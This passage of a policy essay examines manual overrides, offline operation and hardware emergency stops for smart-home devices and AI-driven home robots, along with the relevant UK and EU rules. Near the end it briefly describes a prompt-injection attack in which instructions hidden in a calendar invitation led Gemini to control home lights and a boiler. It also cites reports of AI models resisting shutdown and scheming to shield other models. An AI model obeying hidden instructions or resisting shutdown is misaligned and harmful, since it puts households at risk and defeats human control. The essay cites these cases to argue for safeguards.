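The British approach will soon be tested on heating. The UK Government plans to move the charger rules, with some changes, into wider regulations that would also require certain electric heating products to respond to the grid. The new regulations would revoke the 2021 charger regulations, according to TÜV Rheinland's *UK* page on the plan. The energy department (DESNZ) expected to be ready to lay them before Parliament in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*.

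Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, told the government that people will trust the technology only if they understand how delays and overrides work. It also worried about people who need predictable warmth or struggle with complicated digital controls. Some of the people who most need an override would find it hard to use one that exists only in an app.

### Where a remote command should win

If the law let remote commands override manual controls to keep out a burglar, it would also help a hacker or a former partner with the app. Manufacturers should instead keep the overriding controls inside the home, make their settings last, and separate them from any reset. Survivors of abuse also need a legal route like SB 50, because a dial can't remove an abuser from an account or stop him from watching through a camera.

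Recalls and grid emergencies justify exceptions to the rule that the manual control must win, but only narrow ones:

- **Recalls.** A maker could stop or drain a device against the owner's wishes if a safety authority confirmed a risk of serious injury or fire. The manual shut-off would have to keep working, and the maker would owe a prompt replacement and compensation.
- **Grid emergencies.** A grid operator could limit a car charger, or another large device whose work can wait, for a fixed maximum time and never below a minimum level of power. Households could still override commands to their heating and cooling.

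The second exception is debatable, because an operator that can't reduce air conditioning may have to cut power to whole neighbourhoods instead, and nobody can control their air conditioning in a blackout. A legislature could let operators lock cooling controls as the last step before a blackout, with a temperature limit and an exemption for people with medical needs. The limit would have to apply to the room temperature, because some homes in Colorado became much hotter than the thermostat's setting.

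## Home robots and other devices run by AI

A pet feeder needs little more than a clock and a motor, so its maker can easily design it to work without a server, but some connected feeders missed scheduled meals during an outage in August 2026 (Tangermann, *Internet-Connected Pet Feeders Go Down, Leaving Kitties Hungry*, 2026). Designing a device to work offline is harder when an AI model runs it. An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to do something like hold a conversation or fold a shirt. The most capable models need far more computing power than a speaker contains. If the maker keeps the model on a server and then closes the server, the device loses the abilities the model gave it, and a button can't restore them.

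### Two products that lost their AI model

Moxie was an AI-powered robot for children that cost several hundred dollars. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, told customers it was shutting down and that all Moxies would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Parents would also have to explain to their children why a companion was, in effect, dying, and sales law does not compensate for that kind of loss.

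The servers ran until January 30, 2025, and Embodied used the time to release OpenMoxie, a program that lets owners run a substitute server at home. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, a letter to owners, stressed that they had to install the latest update before the servers closed, or they couldn't connect the robot to the new program. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* reports that OpenMoxie preserved features such as daily missions and reading activities, but that Embodied didn't support it and many owners may have missed the deadline or struggled with the setup. As with VanMoof's bicycle keys, the fix depended on the original servers staying up long enough for owners to act.

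A substitute server in the house doesn't guarantee that the robot Moxie can work offline. If the server sends the child's words to a commercial AI service because the family's computer can't run a good enough model, Moxie still needs the internet and someone still has to pay for that service.

The Humane AI Pin, a $700 wearable assistant, isn't a home device, but it shows how little a device can do once its AI model is unavailable. Humane had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2025), but in February 2025, as part of a sale to the computer maker HP, it gave owners ten days' notice that their pins would lose calls, messages and AI answers (Engadget, *All of Humane's AI pins will stop working in 10 days*). Humane told owners in its FAQ that they could still use "offline features like battery level" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

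TechSpot reported that only buyers whose pins had shipped on or after November 15, 2024 could get a refund. A buyer whose pin shipped a day earlier could use it for at most fifteen weeks.

A duty to work offline would probably have done little for the pin's buyers. Its small processor presumably couldn't have produced the AI answers, so the exemption for functions that need outside data would have covered most of what people had bought it for. A minimum support period would have helped them more, provided that it covered the servers and that someone solvent had to honour it. Moxie's maker had no money, so the release of server software helped owners more than a promise of support would have.

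### What voice assistants can do without a server

Amazon used to let some Echo owners keep their voice recordings at home with a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker turn speech into text on the device. Amazon withdrew the setting on March 28, 2025. In an email to customers, quoted in Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option, will send your Echo voice recordings* (2025), the company explained that Alexa's new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud".

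Few people had been using the setting that Amazon removed. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* notes that it existed on only three Echo models, and only for American users who had set them to English. It was a privacy setting and did not let the Echo work offline, because the device still sent the text of requests to Amazon's servers. Tsai's *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature* points out that the Echo also sent Amazon the audio of calls, messages and announcements. Amazon still lets customers choose not to save their recordings.

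The move to large AI models affects how lawmakers should write a duty to work offline. A speaker with a modest chip can recognise "turn off the heater" from a fixed list of phrases, and Home Assistant's voice system can already handle such commands locally. If the maker replaces the list with a large model on a server, the command could fall outside the local-operation clause in ETSI's draft standard, which covers only functions that don't need a network. A better rule would require makers to keep the old list as a fallback, since it is easy to keep and only has to handle basic commands.

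Robots, by contrast, may be coming to depend less on the internet. In June 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a model for two-armed robots that can run on the robot itself and needs relatively little computing power. Running the model there avoids network delays, which matter more when a robot is holding a glass than when a speaker is reading the weather. A household robot with such a model could keep its basic functions even if its maker went out of business.

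### Why an offline robot is harder to stop

Suppose a robot starts emptying the wrong cupboard onto the kitchen floor, and its owner unplugs the router. If the model that plans the robot's movements runs on a server, new instructions stop arriving. The robot should then stop, if its maker has programmed a safe response to a lost connection. It might finish its last movement first, and smaller onboard programs would still have to keep it balanced.

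If the model runs on the robot itself, the robot will keep working after someone unplugs the router, so only a control on or near the robot can stop it.

Switching off the home network wouldn't necessarily disconnect a robot. NEO, a two-legged home robot from the company 1X, has 5G as well as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, according to 1X's *NEO*. Switching off the electricity wouldn't help much either, because the robot's battery lasts about four hours and it plugs itself in when it needs to charge.

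A home robot that works offline can't be stopped by cutting its internet connection, so a law that requires the AI model in a moving device to run locally should also require a manual off switch on that device. In a thermostat, both features are useful, but having one doesn't make the other more urgent.

### Cutting power without the software

An off button can be just another input to a computer. If the software has frozen, or ignores the input, pressing the button does nothing. A reliable emergency stop avoids this by acting on the electricity supply to the motors:

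1. The button normally lets a small current flow through a pair of contacts. Pressing it forces the contacts apart.
2. The small current had been holding a heavier switch closed between the battery and the motors. Without the current, a spring opens that switch.
3. The motors lose power, whatever commands the robot's computer is sending.
4. The button stays down until someone releases it. Releasing it allows a restart but doesn't cause one.

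A broken wire also interrupts the small current, so the fault stops the robot instead of disabling the button. Designers often use two sets of contacts and two switches in case one sticks. The computer can have its own power supply so that it stays on and records what happened.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories:

| Category | What happens to the motors | What a two-legged robot would do |
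|---|---|---|
| 0 | They lose power immediately | Collapse where it stands |
| 1 | They bring the machine to a controlled stop, then lose power | Kneel or sit, then go limp |
| 2 | They bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep their power | Stand still, but remain able to move |

The standard accepts only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Agilent's *Direct Drive Robot User Guide* describes a laboratory robot with a red button that stops it by cutting the power. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a wheeled robot whose motors stop but keep their torque, or turning force, so that the robot doesn't slide down a slope. That is sensible on a ramp, but if the motors need power to hold the robot in place, the stop looks more like category 2. A mechanical brake could hold the robot with the power off.

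Legs make the choice much harder. NEO is about 1.68 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. If its weight is spread evenly from head to foot, its centre of mass is 0.84 metres above the floor, and a fall releases

30 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.84 m ≈ 247 joules,

the same as dropping a 30-kilogram suitcase from a little above table height. If the robot tipped over stiffly, like a pole of length *L*, its head would hit the floor at √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. That works out at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. A robot with limp joints would crumple and its head would probably land more slowly, but a toddler beside it could still be badly hurt. The Robot Report gives the weight of another humanoid, Figure 02, as 70 kilograms. At the same height, it would release about 580 joules.

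A category 1 stop lets the robot kneel before its power is cut, which shortens the fall. Suppose the robot has two seconds to kneel, after which a timer separate from the main software cuts the power whether or not it has finished. The software still controls the motors during those two seconds, so if the software is faulty, a robot walking at NEO's normal 1.4 metres per second could travel 2.8 metres. Someone whose hand is caught in the robot's grip would want the power off at once, but someone standing below it on the stairs would not, because the robot could fall on them.

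Rainbow Robotics' four-legged robot, RBQ, offers a useful compromise. Pressing a button at its rear makes every joint resist movement and ignore commands, so the robot sinks to the ground under its own weight. The button in the robot's app instead cuts power to all the motors. The legs don't lock, and Rainbow Robotics warns that the robot can still slide, roll or fall on stairs or a slippery floor. The physical button seems to be the better choice for most emergencies.

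Makers of two-legged robots seem to accept that a fall is sometimes the lesser harm. FFTAI's *After Operation Completion*, part of the instructions for a humanoid not sold for home use, lists an imminent fall among the reasons to press the emergency stop. ManualsLib's *NAO EVOLUTION Safety Manual* describes a simpler method for a much smaller robot, which is to pick it up by the chest, even if it is still moving, and hold down the chest button for nine seconds. Pressing the button twice relaxes the motors instead. Picking up a moving robot would be unsafe if it weighed as much as a nine-year-old child.

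### What the home robots of 2026 provide

Few households have had a chance to test any of this. 1X planned to deliver its first NEO robots to homes in 2026, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. Tesla has postponed customer deliveries of its humanoid, Optimus, until late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the delay to the robot's hands, durability and AI.

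1X designed its NEO robot to make contact with people less dangerous. The robot has a soft body, covered joints that can't pinch fingers, and motors that pull on tendons with little energy. 1X also claims a score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a crash-test measure for which American car-safety rules allow up to 700. But its product page doesn't include what kind of collision this score describes, and a falling robot could injure someone more seriously than a gentle arm movement.

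The safety specifications on that page don't list an emergency stop or an off switch. NEO may well have one, but buyers comparing robots should be able to find it there, along with what happens to the robot's legs when someone uses it. The page advertises that owners can control NEO by voice, through an app, and from anywhere in the world with a virtual-reality headset. They can also schedule a 1X employee to guide the robot remotely through a chore it hasn't learned. These options are convenient, but each is another source of remote commands. The rule that a manual control must override other commands would have to apply to all of them, including those from the employee.

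Memo, from the American company Sunday Robotics, has wheels and two arms on a telescoping spine. It can stand without power, so a category 0 stop is much less likely to make it fall over, although the maker would still need to keep the spine and arms from dropping. humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026) reports that Sunday planned an invitation-only trial in homes for late 2026. In Sunday's own tests, Memo folded 778 of 785 garments in homes new to it. During the tests, a child in one home wandered in to play beside it.

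Sunday's success rate for Memo works out to about one failure in 112 garments, or one every eleven days for a family that washes ten garments a day. A badly folded shirt doesn't injure anyone, though, and the success rate doesn't measure how quickly Memo stops when someone tells it to. A robot could pass the laundry test every time and have no usable stop. Regulators should ask for both the success rate and the stopping time.

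### Three European texts, and the gaps between them

From January 20, 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery will require most machines to have at least one emergency stop that people can see clearly and reach quickly. The stop must end the danger as fast as possible without creating another, so a maker of walking robots would have to address the risk of the robot falling when it is stopped. The main exceptions are hand-held machines and those for which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk.

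The regulation requires a maker to consider hazards that could arise as a machine's behaviour changes through learning. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must communicate what it is going to do and why. The maker also needs an outside assessor if a machine-learning system that can change its own behaviour performs a safety function, such as recognising a child and stopping the robot's arm. This rule wouldn't cover a model that only decides how to fold trousers.

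However, the regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. The radio rules cover robots with Wi-Fi, so a robot sold only for housework is probably excluded, though it is debatable whether a walking humanoid is a "household appliance". The exclusion doesn't extend to electrically operated furniture, so a motorised bed has to meet the machinery rules even if a housework robot doesn't. If the maker sold the same robot to hotels, it would be harder to describe as intended for domestic use. Hotel staff could then have a legal right to an emergency stop, while families with a robot sold only for housework would not.

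ISO 13482 is an international safety standard for personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch and carry things for people. It covers emergency stops as well as protective stops, which the robot triggers automatically when it detects a hazard. It is voluntary, and the 2014 edition excludes toys and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. NEO's listed top running speed is about 22 km/h (6.2 metres per second), so it may be just outside the standard unless 1X limits the speed for homes. ISO has also been working on a standard for robots that must actively keep their balance, but only industrial ones.

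Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop button for the AI itself. People overseeing a high-risk AI system must, as appropriate and proportionate, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Because a similar procedure is enough, a button in an app could comply. The EU has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

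Most home assistants aren't high-risk under the act, because its list of high-risk uses doesn't include conversation or housework. AI that acts as a safety component can be high-risk, but generally only if product law requires an outside assessor to check the product. The list does include recognising emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice. A companion robot that inferred whether a child was sad could therefore be covered, while one that only noticed a smile might not be.

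| Home product | Machinery Regulation | ISO 13482, 2014 edition | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | Outside | Outside | Usually outside |
| Robot vacuum | Outside | Probably outside | Usually outside |
| Talking robot toy | Mostly outside, because toy law covers it | Outside | Possibly inside, if it infers emotions |
| Walking robot for chores | Probably outside, if only for homes | Inside up to 20 km/h, but voluntary | Usually outside |
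| Robot lawnmower | Probably inside, as garden machinery | Outside | Usually outside |

Voice assistants and robot vacuums therefore usually fall outside all three, and a walking robot that is fast enough could too. This hardly matters for a speaker, because its owner can unplug it, but it is a serious gap for a robot that can lift 70 kilograms, as 1X says NEO can. General safety law still applies, and the appliance standard's rules on remote operation may require a visible stop switch, but they were written for machines that stay where someone puts them.

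A legislature could fill the gap with a short rule for home devices that move on their own and are heavy or strong enough to injure someone. These devices would need a physical stop that works without the main software, a time limit on any controlled stop, and a safe response to a lost connection. A tester could check all three in an afternoon. In a further test, the robot would have to fall, kneel or settle in front of a crash-test dummy the size of a small child.

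### When the command comes through the assistant

An AI assistant can misuse a device that is working properly. In 2025, the security researchers Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that instructions hidden in ordinary content, such as a calendar invitation, could make Google's Gemini assistant operate a home's lights, shutters and boiler. The devices accepted Gemini's commands because the user had given it permission to control them, so an attacker did not need to hack the devices themselves.

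A manual control on the boiler would let someone at home overrule the assistant, if they noticed the command and the manual setting stayed in place. The owner would also need a way to disconnect the assistant without losing the boiler's own controls. For locks and heating, the safest design requires confirmation on a separate screen or button before the device accepts a risky command from an assistant. This protects people even when the assistant has misunderstood an honest request.

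In experiments, some AI models have acted to avoid being shut down, and Fortune reported in April 2026 that researchers had found models secretly scheming to protect other models from shutdown. The experiments did not test home robots, but they are another reason to keep the model out of the stop circuit, because a switch made of a spring and a pair of contacts works whatever the model does.

### What a switch in the home can't stop

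An emergency stop works only if someone can reach it. A button on a robot's back is no help to a person who has fallen and is lying in front of the robot. A wireless stop button worn around the neck, like the alarms some older people wear, would be easier to press. The robot would have to stop whenever it lost the wireless signal, because otherwise a flat battery could disable the button without anyone knowing. Owners might find these unwanted stops so annoying that they left the button in a drawer.

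Sometimes nobody is home while a robot works. 1X suggests that owners of its NEO robot schedule chores and return to a cleaner house. If NEO leaves a tap running, the owner needs a remote stop, which works only if the robot is connected and its software responds. A law could allow anyone with authorised access to stop a robot remotely but require someone to check it in person before it restarts. This would reverse the usual priority for remote commands, which seems reasonable when the command is only to stop and the robot can stop safely.

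A household's switch also protects only that household. By February 2026, Fortune had reported that one man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums. An owner who knew about it could have switched off their own vacuum, but the company running the service could have cut off his access to all of them. The same would be true of a faulty model that controlled thousands of robots from one server.

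Switching off a device may not stop the work it began, either. If someone asks a speaker to have an assistant buy groceries every Friday and then unplugs the speaker, the groceries keep arriving, because the assistant runs on a server and has the account details it needs. It could also keep sending commands to the door lock. The owner has to cancel the assistant's access through the company that runs it. If the app and the speaker are the only ways to do that, unplugging the speaker leaves only the app.
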